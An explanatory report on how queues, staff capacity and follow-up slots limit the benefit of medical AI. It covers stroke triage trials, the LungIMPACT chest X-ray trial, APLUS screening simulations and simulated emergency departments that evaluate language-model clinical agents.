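Sridharan and colleagues recommend a factorial study, in which radiologists would work with triage alone, drafting alone, both, and neither. Judging by the queueing model, the two effects probably would not add up. If the radiologist in the one-reader example took 77% less time per scan and received the same number of scans, the traffic intensity would fall from 0.8 to 0.18 and the average wait from 40 minutes to about 30 seconds, so triage could save almost no time. If a hospital used the faster reading to give each radiologist more scans,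 the queue would return and triage would be useful again.

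## From a faster report to a better outcome: staff capacity, costs and treatment

A faster report helps a patient only if somebody can act on it sooner. Suppose a radiologist reports a blocked brain artery 40 minutes after the scan, and the hospital then calls in the clot-removal team, which needs 30 minutes to get ready. Treatment starts at minute 70. If a triage device gets the report out at minute 5, treatment starts at minute 35, 35 minutes sooner. Now suppose the hospital calls the team as soon as it suspects a stroke, and the team is ready 45 minutes after the scan. Treatment then starts at minute 45 with or without the device.

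The triage simulators give the same saving for both hospitals, because they stop the clock when the radiologist opens the scan.

### Converting minutes into disability after a stroke

Thompson and colleagues did carry their calculation through to patients. On the chart that shows minutes saved for each point on the ROC plot, they added scales for stroke outcomes. The conversion rate comes from a 2016 meta-analysis by Saver and colleagues of thrombectomy, the procedure in which a doctor threads a catheter into the blocked artery and pulls out the clot. For every 15 minutes sooner that treatment starts, 3.9% of patients end up less disabled. The FDA group extended this rate in a straight line. At their best operating point, which saves roughly 40 minutes, they arrived at about 11% of patients less disabled, or one in nine. (A straight line through 3.9% gives 10.4% for 40 minutes, and 9.4% for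 the 36 minutes that the device saves at its usual threshold.)

The straight-line estimate fails in a busier department. If the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, the formula gives a saving of 176 minutes, which would leave 46% of stroke patients less disabled. But no stroke centre leaves a suspected stroke in the queue for three hours, so the device could not save that much time.

The 11% therefore depends on two assumptions besides linearity: that the scan would otherwise have waited its turn behind routine work, and that every minute saved in the queue makes the procedure start a minute earlier. A trial that measures the time from hospital arrival to the procedure can check both at once.

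### Stroke software in Houston

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, ran such a trial of the Viz.ai software at four stroke centres in the Houston area. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the software and the hospitals switch it on one after another, here six weeks apart. They couldn't randomise individual patients, because doctors would not have known from one stroke to the next whether to expect an alert. The order of the hospitals was random, except that the large academic hospital went last because it had so many trainees to prepare. This design helps to separate the software's effect from the gradual improvement that stroke centres are always working towards.

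The trial covered 243 patients who had a thrombectomy between January 2021 and February 2022. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes without the software and 88 with it. After adjustment for age, sex and severity, the saving was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), of which 9.8 minutes came between the CT scan and the procedure.

So patients were treated sooner, but by far fewer minutes than the queueing example predicts. The four hospitals already scanned every suspected stroke patient immediately and had doctors assessing them around the clock, in person by day and by video at night, so there was no 40-minute queue to skip. The software also did more than the simulations include. It sent an alert to the whole team's phones within about five minutes, let them view the images there and gave them a shared message thread. Martinez-Gutierrez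 and colleagues think this helped staff work in parallel, and that some of the gain may have come from people moving faster because colleagues could see the alert.

At the FDA group's rate, saving 11.2 minutes would leave about 3 patients in 100 less disabled, with a range of 1 to 5 from the confidence interval. The trial was much too small to detect an effect of that size. At 90 days, 42% of patients with the software and 32% of those without it were living independently, but the p-value was 0.47, and the adjusted odds ratio could have been anything from 0.42 to 4.0. Probably only about a quarter of the 243 patients had a 90-day score, because scores for all of them would have given a considerably lower p-value and a considerably narrower range for the odds ratio. To detect a rise in independence from 32% to 35%, an ordinary trial would need almost 4,000 patients in each group. The four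 hospitals expected about 200 eligible patients a year, so they would have needed nearly 40 years.

Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a statistically significant drop. By the conversion rate, only 3 patients in 100 would improve at all from a gain of 11 minutes, so the time saved can't plausibly explain a drop that large. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation. They noted that somewhat fewer patients in the software period had a blocked internal carotid artery, a predictor of death after thrombectomy. They also doubted that conversion rates like the FDA group's apply to ordinary hospitals, since the rates come from trials with strict limits on age, severity and time since the stroke.

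The trial included only patients who had the procedure, so it can't show whether the software led more patients to have it. *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* (Sheth, 2023) addresses that question with data from a cluster-randomised trial at several centres, where the thrombectomy rate did not change significantly.

Hospitals can save a similar number of minutes without AI. *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy* compares hospitals in a large stroke registry by how they organise the work. Hospitals that shared images through the cloud started the procedure about 8 minutes sooner than those that did not (confidence interval 3 to 11). Those that assessed patients directly in the procedure room started 13 minutes sooner, and those that let one specialist decide on eligibility instead of two started 19 minutes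 sooner, though that last estimate is very uncertain (2 to 29). The hospitals chose their own methods, so other differences between them may explain part of the gaps. Even so, because the Houston software also added cloud sharing, some of its 11-minute saving may have little to do with detecting clots.

By 2021, before the Houston results existed, US Medicare was paying hospitals extra for this kind of software in recognition of improved patient outcomes. The evidence at the time came mostly from before-and-after studies at single hospitals, which researchers still publish. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 patients from before a hospital adopted the Viz.ai product with 138 from afterwards and reported faster treatment. The data span four years, so other improvements may have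 contributed, and one of the researchers works for Viz.ai.

### Chest X-rays and the wait for a CT scan

In stroke care, a team is ready to act as soon as a scan is reported, but patients with suspected lung cancer usually wait between steps. In England, a patient whose general practitioner suspects a lung problem has a chest X-ray, usually goes home, and may later get an appointment for a CT scan. The national pathway allows 72 hours between an abnormal X-ray and the CT. In April 2025, the median wait was two days for the report on an X-ray requested by general practice and 15 days for a chest CT.

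The LungIMPACT trial switched AI prioritisation of X-rays on and off by day to test whether it speeds up this path. The trial ran in five NHS hospital trusts from July 2023 to December 2024. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, published in March 2026, gives these medians:

| | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
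| X-ray to CT, all CTs | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to CT, CTs within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| X-ray to start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the reporting time changed significantly, and the trial found no difference in the stage of the cancers. The time to any CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because many of the scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, so the researchers also counted CTs within 14 days separately. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* covered more encouraging interim results from 2024, but the final analysis did not confirm them.

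The saving of 12.9 hours is about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. Even if every hour had carried through, the trial could not have detected it, since the researchers had planned for a reduction of ten days. The result is therefore weak evidence that later steps cancelled out the saving. The patients scanned soonest provide better evidence. With prioritisation, 88 patients had their CT on the same day as the X-ray and 241 had it within the 72 hours, compared with 84 and 236 without it. If quicker reports had led to quicker scans, the effect should have shown up here first.

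Even the 12.9 hours may be an overestimate. X-rays typically waited about two days, so those from prioritisation days and ordinary days probably sat on the same worklist. Flagged X-rays from prioritisation days could then overtake X-rays from ordinary days. That would lengthen the waits in the comparison group and make the benefit look larger than it would be in a hospital that prioritised every day.

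An earlier trial by some of the same researchers found a much larger effect than any in LungIMPACT. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) had radiographers report X-rays immediately, so that patients with suspicious findings could go straight to a CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues thought rapid progress to CT was the likely reason. The trial had only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

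Whether the report is ready after 34 hours or 47, the patient has gone home and somebody still has to book the scan. If it is ready within minutes, the patient is still in the building. At least for these patients, a faster report therefore has almost no benefit until it comes soon enough to change what happens next, and then it may save several weeks. A conversion rate like the one for stroke would miss this, because the benefit is not proportional to the minutes saved.

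The LungIMPACT researchers blame limited capacity, both for immediate reporting and for the tests and appointments that follow. They recommend against worklist prioritisation in this setting, and suggest that an AI flag might instead trigger an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set of follow-up tests. Their data also contain a hint that the contents of the report matter more than its timing. When both the AI and the radiologist found something abnormal, patients with cancer were diagnosed after a median of 38 days. For the 53 patients whose X-ray the AI marked as abnormal but the radiologist did not, the median was 106 days. The researchers know of only a few clear mistakes among these cases, so a second look would not have closed the whole 68-day gap, but prioritisation saved only half a day.

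The trial's cost analysis is still to come, but the researchers call the costs of prioritisation considerable and avoidable. They cite a service in Scotland where the mean time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after it introduced a chest X-ray AI, at an extra cost of £3.59 per X-ray. The service had also hired a radiologist, administrative support and a pathway navigator, so it is unclear how much of the seven-day reduction was due to the AI. In LungIMPACT, about one X-ray in 167 led to a diagnosis of lung cancer, so an extra £3.59 per X-ray would come to roughly £600 per cancer diagnosed. For the 2.2 million chest X-rays that general practices in England request each year, it would come to about £8 million.

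### More flags than follow-up slots

Limited capacity causes delays, and when there are too few appointments, some of the patients a model correctly flags never get one.

A clinic sees 200 patients a day, 20 of whom have the disease, and uses the usual model, with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. The model flags 39 patients, 19 of whom have the disease. If staff can follow up only 10 patients and pick them at random from the 39, they find about 5 of the 20. With a perfect model and the same 10 slots, they would find 10. With the usual model and enough slots for all 39, they would find 19, so this clinic would gain more from adding slots than from improving the model.

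It can also gain a lot without either, by changing how it fills the slots. The model gives each patient a score, so staff could start with the highest scores instead of choosing at random. The next table uses the two models from the earlier comparison of ROC curves, with AUCs of 0.979 and 0.883, and shows how many sick patients staff find each day:

| Follow-up slots | Stronger model, random choice among the flagged | Stronger model, highest scores first | Weaker model, highest scores first | Perfect model |
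|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 39 | 19 | 19 | 14.4 | 20 |

With 10 slots, the weaker model used well finds more sick patients than the stronger model does when staff choose at random among the patients it flags. Random choice is roughly what happens when a clinic shows staff only a flag and they take patients in order of arrival. The stronger model used well is almost as good as a perfect one.

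Net benefit, the number of true positives after a deduction for false ones, changes in the same way. At a risk threshold of 10%, the stronger model's net benefit is 0.084 per patient if staff follow up every flag. With only 10 slots, it falls to 0.022 if they are filled at random and 0.048 if the highest scores go first. A perfect model could reach 0.05 with the same 10 slots. An ordinary decision curve would show 0.084 for the stronger model however many slots there were, overstating its value to this clinic by a factor of nearly two if the highest scores go first and about four if slots are filled at random. The usual weight on false positives is also too small here, because it covers the harm of an unnecessary follow-up but not the harm to a patient who may be ill and loses a slot to a false alarm. If slots are the only limit, the clinic does best to raise the threshold until the number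 of flags matches the number of slots.

A good prediction can also be wasted because staff cannot act on it in time. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose surgical patients for a nurse's visit that might prevent a readmission. The model's scores appear at a steady rate all week, and each patient goes home 24 hours after the score appears. A nurse who visits every morning can see every patient the model flags, but one who visits only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings can see just 43% of them, however accurate the model is. Producing the score a day earlier would raise that figure to 86%, which might well be worth some loss of accuracy.

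### Simulating a whole care pathway with APLUS

Real clinics have several of these limits at once, and a general-purpose simulator can combine them. APLUS (short for A Python Library for Usefulness Simulations) is one, published in 2023 by Michael Wornow and colleagues, who tried it on a screening programme at Stanford Health Care. The user describes the workflow in a text file with four kinds of entry:

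- States are the steps a patient can be in, such as "alert appears in the record" or "specialist assessment".
- Transitions are the rules for moving between states. A rule can depend on the patient (the score is above the threshold), on chance (the doctor reads 80% of alerts) or on time.
- Resources are things that run out and refill, such as a specialist's appointments.
- Utilities are values attached to the final states, which say how good each outcome is for each kind of patient.

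APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* works through the Stanford example, peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the limbs. About half of the people who have it notice no symptoms. In 2022, Ghanzouri and colleagues built three models to detect it from patients' health records: a deep learning model with an AUC of 0.96, a random forest with 0.91 and a logistic regression with 0.81. The simulation covers 500 days with an average of 35 visitors a day, drawn from 4,452 real patients whose diagnoses and scores from all three models are on file. The triage simulators replace the AI with two probabilities, but here each patient has an actual score from each model. Disease severity is still assigned at random, so the simulated models miss mild and severe cases about equally often.

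After interviewing practitioners, the APLUS team modelled two workflows. In the nurse-driven one, a central team reviews all the day's scores and can test a fixed number of patients, either those with the highest scores or a random selection of those above a threshold. In the doctor-driven one, an alert appears in the patient's record during the visit, but the doctor may not read it. The tutorial cites research in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. In both workflows, the next step is the ankle-brachial index (ABI), a cheap test that compares blood pressure in the ankle with that in the arm. A low value means narrowed arteries, and patients with a clearly low value go to a specialist.

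The utilities multiply a patient's remaining years of life:

| | Untreated | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Moderate disease | 0.85 | 0.9 | – |
| Severe disease | 0.6 | – | 0.68 |

APLUS reports each model's gain over treating nobody as a percentage of the gain the model would bring in a clinic with no limits. This figure depends on the workflow as much as on the model, and the tutorial's settings are detailed enough to work out which limits matter in the doctor-driven version. Doctors read 80% of alerts and order the test for 95% of those patients, and 80% of referred patients manage to book. The specialist sees two patients a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and patients who find no appointment within 30 days give up. The figures below also assume a prevalence of 10%.

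| Share of alerts read | Sick patients seeking an appointment per week, model with 90% sensitivity | Same, 60% sensitivity | Sick patients seen per week (90% / 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 / 1.9 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 / 4.7 |
| 80% | 11.3 | 7.5 | 6.0 / 6.0 |
| 100% | 14.1 | 9.4 | 6.0 / 6.0 |

If doctors ignore nearly all alerts, neither model helps much. If they read at least about two thirds of them, both models fill the specialist's six weekly appointments, and the more sensitive one mostly adds to the number of people who wait 30 days and give up. It also finds a few more mild cases that the doctor can treat without a specialist, but those account for only about 6% of the possible benefit. At the tutorial's setting, where doctors read 80% of alerts and the false-positive rate is 10%, the more sensitive model achieves about a third of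 the benefit it would have in a clinic with no limits. Unread alerts, missing tests and failed bookings alone would reduce the benefit to about 60%, and the shortage of appointments accounts for the rest of the reduction.

The tutorial's script also simulates a specialist who sees five patients a day. This gives 15 appointments a week, enough for everyone in the table. With that capacity, the more sensitive model gets 50% more patients to the specialist than the less sensitive one, so its extra accuracy becomes useful.

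The specialist's capacity also limits the nurse-driven workflow. If the nurses test the five highest-scoring patients each day, and the scores follow normal distributions, the three models find about 2.9, 2.4 and 1.7 of the 3.5 visitors with the disease. Even the logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.81, would send the specialist more patients than six appointments can hold. With one specialist working three days a week, the three models would therefore help the patients who need that specialist nearly equally, even though one has a clearly higher AUC than the others.

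The order of the waiting list matters more than the choice of model. The tutorial's file for the doctor-driven workflow gives out appointments in random order. Starting with the patients who have the lowest ABI would increase the benefit from the same six appointments by about 45%, with no change to the AI.

That 45%, like every other result of the simulation, depends on the utilities. The simulation assumes that patients with an ABI between 0.45 and 0.55 will need surgery if untreated, but can manage on medication if the specialist sees them in time. Treatment raises their utility from 0.6 to 0.9. These patients are 16% of the people with the disease but account for more than half of the possible benefit. If early medication prevents surgery less reliably than assumed, the programme brings much less benefit, however good the model is. The utilities come from clinicians and an earlier study,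 so anyone using the simulation should vary them as well as the appointments.

Because such a simulation needs only a model's error rates, a hospital can run it before the model exists. *Many happy returns* (2024) took this approach with hospital blood banks, which throw away platelets that reach the end of their short shelf life. The researchers wanted to predict which units a ward would send back unused. They first simulated the blood bank with imaginary models of different accuracy, to learn how good the predictions would have to be to reduce waste, and only then trained a real model. In *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, the researchers plan to build the model first. They will develop an algorithm to find people with this often overlooked connective tissue disorder, then use APLUS to estimate what it can achieve with the available specialists,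 clinic capacity and follow-up rates, before they commit significant resources to installing it.

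## Simulated hospitals for AI that makes many decisions in a row

A triage device or a screening model makes one judgement about each patient, so a simulator can represent it by two error rates or, as APLUS does, by a score. Researchers increasingly propose using language models as clinical agents that question the patient, order tests, read the results, choose a treatment and decide whether the patient can go home. An agent chooses its next step based on the last result, so a single sensitivity and specificity can't describe it.

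An agent's decisions for one patient also affect the others. Suppose an emergency department has one MRI scanner and a scan takes 40 minutes. The agent orders a scan for a patient with long-standing back pain. Ten minutes into the scan, a patient arrives whose spinal cord may be under pressure. That patient's scan can't start for another 30 minutes and ends 70 minutes after arrival. A test that marked the two cases separately might give both orders full marks. The AI in the reading-room simulators only changed the order of work that was arriving anyway, whereas an agent creates work and can create too much of it.

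### What the Clinical Environment Simulator was meant to be

In *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (*Nature Medicine*, March 2026), Luo, Kim and colleagues proposed a simulator for this problem. A hospital engine would track beds, staff workloads and equipment, while a patient engine would simulate how each patient's disease progresses and responds to the AI's actions. The AI would act through an electronic health record, as a doctor does.

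Luo and colleagues proposed scoring both clinical outcomes and hospital operations. According to mHealth Spot's *Medical AI gets its own flight simulator for training*, the clinical measures are survival, timing of treatment and adherence to guidelines, and the operational measures are length of stay, emergency department throughput and use of resources. An AI that ordered every test for one patient could therefore lose on the operational score what it gained on the clinical one. They also proposed stress tests with several emergencies at once or a failure of the hospital's systems.

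In June 2026 the trade press presented the simulator as a finished product. HLTH's *SNUH and Harvard Launch First Virtual Hospital for Medical AI Validation* (2026) describes a launch by Seoul National University Hospital and Harvard Medical School. The article refers to the *Nature Medicine* paper, whose abstract describes what the simulator "would use". Neither press report gives a score for any AI system. But a working version existed. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, credit Luo's group with checks on 78 simulated scenarios and on 48 encounters handled by doctors or AI agents. Their paper, from September 2026, shares several authors with the proposal and gives the most detailed account of the simulator in use.

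### Twelve patients in a six-hour shift

Yuan and colleagues ran a discrete-event simulation that advances in turns of five simulated minutes. Twelve patients arrive during a six-hour emergency shift. The department has four beds, six nurses, one laboratory analyser and one of each kind of scanner. The AI is the only emergency doctor, though it can consult simulated specialists. A full history and examination takes 10 minutes of the AI's time, and an MRI takes 40 minutes. When patients compete for a bed or a machine, the most urgent goes first.

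With these numbers, beds are scarcer than the doctor's time. Twelve full examinations take only a third of the shift. But four beds for six hours allow an average of two hours per patient, and a single PCR panel (a laboratory test for infections) takes 125 minutes. An agent that kept every patient in bed until the last result came back could soon have no beds for new arrivals.

Each patient has a severity class. Mild cases never get worse. A moderate case, such as pneumonia, starts to deteriorate after 90 to 120 minutes, and a severe one, such as a brain haemorrhage, after 30 to 60 minutes, unless the agent has completed a list of critical actions. The agent doesn't know the deadline. If a severe patient's heart rate or other vital signs pass a limit, the resulting emergency occupies the doctor for 20 to 30 minutes while everyone else waits.

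OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generates the patients' vital signs, test results and answers. The same model then grades each patient's care from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and disposition (where the patient goes next). These are the average scores over ten shifts:

| System | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
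| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Claude Code with clinical tools and a manual | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the Gemini version dates from November 2025. Asclepius uses the same Claude model and adds a manual that another AI rewrites between shifts, a library of treatment guidance, and three helper agents that choose the next patient, form diagnoses and check for missing treatments.

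The last two rows resemble the earlier case of two devices with the same AUC but different savings in minutes. The diagnosis scores in these rows are practically identical, so a test of diagnosis alone would not have shown the difference in whether patients got the right treatment in time. Among patients the AI diagnosed correctly, the share who received no treatment specific to their disease was 19% without the additions and 9% with them.

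The timeliness score partly counts missing critical actions a second time, because it can't exceed 3 if any are missing. The advantage in critical actions remained significant on the four shifts that played no part in rewriting the manual, but the advantage in timeliness did not.

Yuan and colleagues also found that, without Asclepius, the AI gave much faster care to patients with mild problems than to those with severe ones. The gap in timeliness was 1.13 points without Asclepius and 0.23 with it. But they defined the severe patients as the 20 whose overall care the grader had rated worst in the run without Asclepius. Any group picked for its bad results will tend to do better in a second run, even with the same AI, and each system ran each shift only once. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from how they selected the patients.

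It is unclear whether competition for beds and staff caused the failures. Yuan and colleagues attribute them to the load of a long shift with many patients, and the AI did get worse as the shift went on. The share of patients it sent on after ordering at most one treatment rose from 16% in the first two hours to 57% in the last two. Giving the AI the same twelve patients one at a time, or running the shift with eight beds instead of four, would test that explanation. The paper covers only one department, with one level of staffing.

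The results also leave out much of what the proposal promised on the operational side. All four scores concern the individual patient, so the results don't include length of stay, throughput or waits for a bed. They also include no system failures or sudden rush of emergencies. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026), from another group, does simulate a rush. It uses a model of a Boston emergency department, in which patients wait for beds, clinicians and imaging, to produce records of a mass casualty incident. The records are for testing machine-learning models, and no AI makes the decisions in that department.

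### Benchmarks with one patient at a time

Most simulated clinics for language models have no queue. Yuan and colleagues describe earlier ones as single-patient and untimed, and the descriptions of the three best-known examples support this.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) simulates a consultation. One language model plays the doctor and another the patient, a third agent returns test results, and a moderator runs the encounter. The main score is whether the diagnosis is right. The simulated patients also rate their confidence in the doctor, their willingness to follow the advice and whether they would come back. The cases include exam questions that the researchers turned into conversations, and some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of what it was on the original questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and human doctors scored about the same, so the format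 itself must be fairly hard. The project began in 2024 and tested models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

*CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a whole care pathway, from registration through a specialist's consultation and tests to a final diagnosis and treatment plan. The patient returns to the specialist if the evidence is still unclear. Thirteen measures cover the result (for example, whether the correct diagnosis is among the top three), the process and the doctor's conduct towards the patient. The nine models tested date from December 2024 to September 2025. GPT-5, from August 2025, had the correct diagnosis among its top three in 45% of cases, more than any other model.

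GPT-5 also used only 7% of the results of the tests it ordered. Zhu and colleagues attribute this low score to excessive testing. In CP-Env, excessive testing lowers a model's score by a few points on two of the thirteen measures and delays nobody, because results appear in the record without anyone occupying a scanner. In one of the paper's examples, a 72-year-old with a scalp lump present since birth gets an MRI, a separate MRI of the veins, a CT and an ultrasound. That may be reasonable for one patient, but in a department with one scanner of each kind, the model with the best diagnoses in CP-Env could well cause the longest queues.

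In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built MedSP1000 from teaching materials for standardized patients, the trained actors who play patients in medical schools. It has 1,638 cases and 24,602 pass-or-fail items, such as whether the model gives a clot-dissolving drug within the permitted time. One language model plays the patient, and another, the environment controller, returns test results and moves the case from one stage to the next.

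| Model | Released | Items completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 54.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | March 2026 | 51.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | January 2026 | 40.0% |
| MedGemma (medical) | July 2025 | 39.5% |

MedSP1000 comes closer to simulating a changing patient than the other two, because the patient's condition can worsen during a case. But the stages follow a fixed script, so every model faces the same course of events, and the patient gets worse at the scripted point however quickly the model acted before. Turns are unlimited, and the controller checks whether to move on only when the model declares the current stage finished. For most models, the share of items completed rose with the length of the encounter. That makes sense for a single patient in a teaching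 exercise, where there is no penalty for asking another question. In the Clinical Environment Simulator, the same thoroughness would use up the doctor's minutes.

None of the three benchmarks includes waiting, workload or shared resources. They can show whether a model knows what to ask and what to do, but not how many patients one AI agent could safely look after.

### Where the patient's behaviour comes from

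A simulated hospital, unlike a simulated reading room, needs patients who answer questions, produce test results and get better or worse. A language model usually generates some or all of this.

Simulated patients make mistakes. In the CP-Env example, the doctor asks the patient with the scalp lump for the scan reports, and the patient replies that none of the scans has been done, although the record lists all four as completed. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain discharge instructions, uses another model to check the conversation for such errors at every turn. Liang and colleagues had twelve clinicians review 100 finished encounters, and 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings are good evidence that the simulated patients kept to their scripts, but not that real patients would have behaved the same way.

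In AgentClinic, the doctor's accuracy also varied substantially with the model that played the patient. A doctor model may do better with a patient from its own model family. CP-Env's patient is GPT-OSS-120B and MedSP1000's is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both models are also among the doctors tested. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI graders favour their own family, avoided this problem by using one patient model unrelated to any of the doctors.

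GPT-4.1 both simulated the patients and graded the care, so Yuan and colleagues had four other models regrade the same encounters. Asclepius kept its advantage with every grader, so grader bias probably doesn't explain it. Testing whether the advantage depends on GPT-4.1's simulated patients would require rerunning the shifts with another model simulating them.

The rules for how patients deteriorate are harder to check than the conversations. In the Clinical Environment Simulator, a severe patient's deadline falls at random between 30 and 60 minutes, so treatment after 25 minutes is as good as treatment after 5. If every time in that range is equally likely, treatment after 45 minutes is too late for half the patients, and treatment after 60 is too late for all of them. The FDA group's conversion rate for stroke instead assumes a steady loss, so saving 20 minutes at any point in the hour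 would leave about 5 more patients in 100 less disabled. If an AI already treats everyone within half an hour, treating them sooner would improve its results under the steady-loss rule but not under the deadline rule.

Luo's group had a doctor review 2,802 items of simulator output for plausibility, and the doctor agreed with an automated checker on 92.5% of them, though plausible output can still be incorrect. According to mHealth Spot, specialists wrote the disease templates, and Seong-Eun Kim, one of the researchers, concedes that a virtual hospital can't perfectly predict human physiology. The simulator in *ResidencyRL* (2026) avoids this problem by not modeling the effects of treatment, and an automated grader judges the plan instead. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) connects Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a simulator already used to train human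 clinicians.

Another option is to replay real records, but these contain only what happened. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) replays emergency visits for chest pain and charges the AI for each test it requests. If the AI requests a reasonable test that the treating doctors never ordered, it is told that no result exists and is still charged. *ClinEnv* (2026) replays whole hospital admissions and scores the AI against decisions taken from the records, without using a language model as the grader. Neither can show what would have happened if a patient had been treated differently.

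Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, learn the rules from patient records. They trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV, a large database from a Boston hospital, to predict how a patient's condition develops, and connected it to a simulated intensive care unit where patients compete for beds and staff. For 670 patients left out of the training data, the average simulated stay was 2.92 days, against 2.80 in reality. The simulation was less accurate on other measures, with 44% of patients starting breathing support and 5.3% dying in the unit, compared with 30% and 7.6% in reality.

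Small errors in simulating patients can cause large errors in predicted admissions and waiting times. Li and colleagues compared their network with a conventional model that has only a handful of patient states. Both reproduced the hourly mix of patients in the unit with an error under 2%. But with 12 beds, the network's simulation admitted 66% of the patients who needed a bed, after an average wait of 44 hours, while the conventional model's admitted 83%, after 25 hours. With 32 beds, both admitted everyone almost immediately. Both simulations showed that more beds help, but they gave very different estimates of how much. Small errors in the Chicago reading times had a similar effect.

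Hospital records hold few examples of what happens when treatment is badly delayed, and collecting more data will not easily fix this. Doctors rarely leave a patient with sepsis untreated for three hours, and the patients who did wait may have differed from the rest. An AI agent can cause such a delay by neglecting someone during a crowded shift. For now, simulators may have to rely on deadlines written by experts for these cases. Evaluators can at least rerun the same shift with shorter and longer deadlines, and with another model playing the patients, to see whether the ranking of the AI systems changes.
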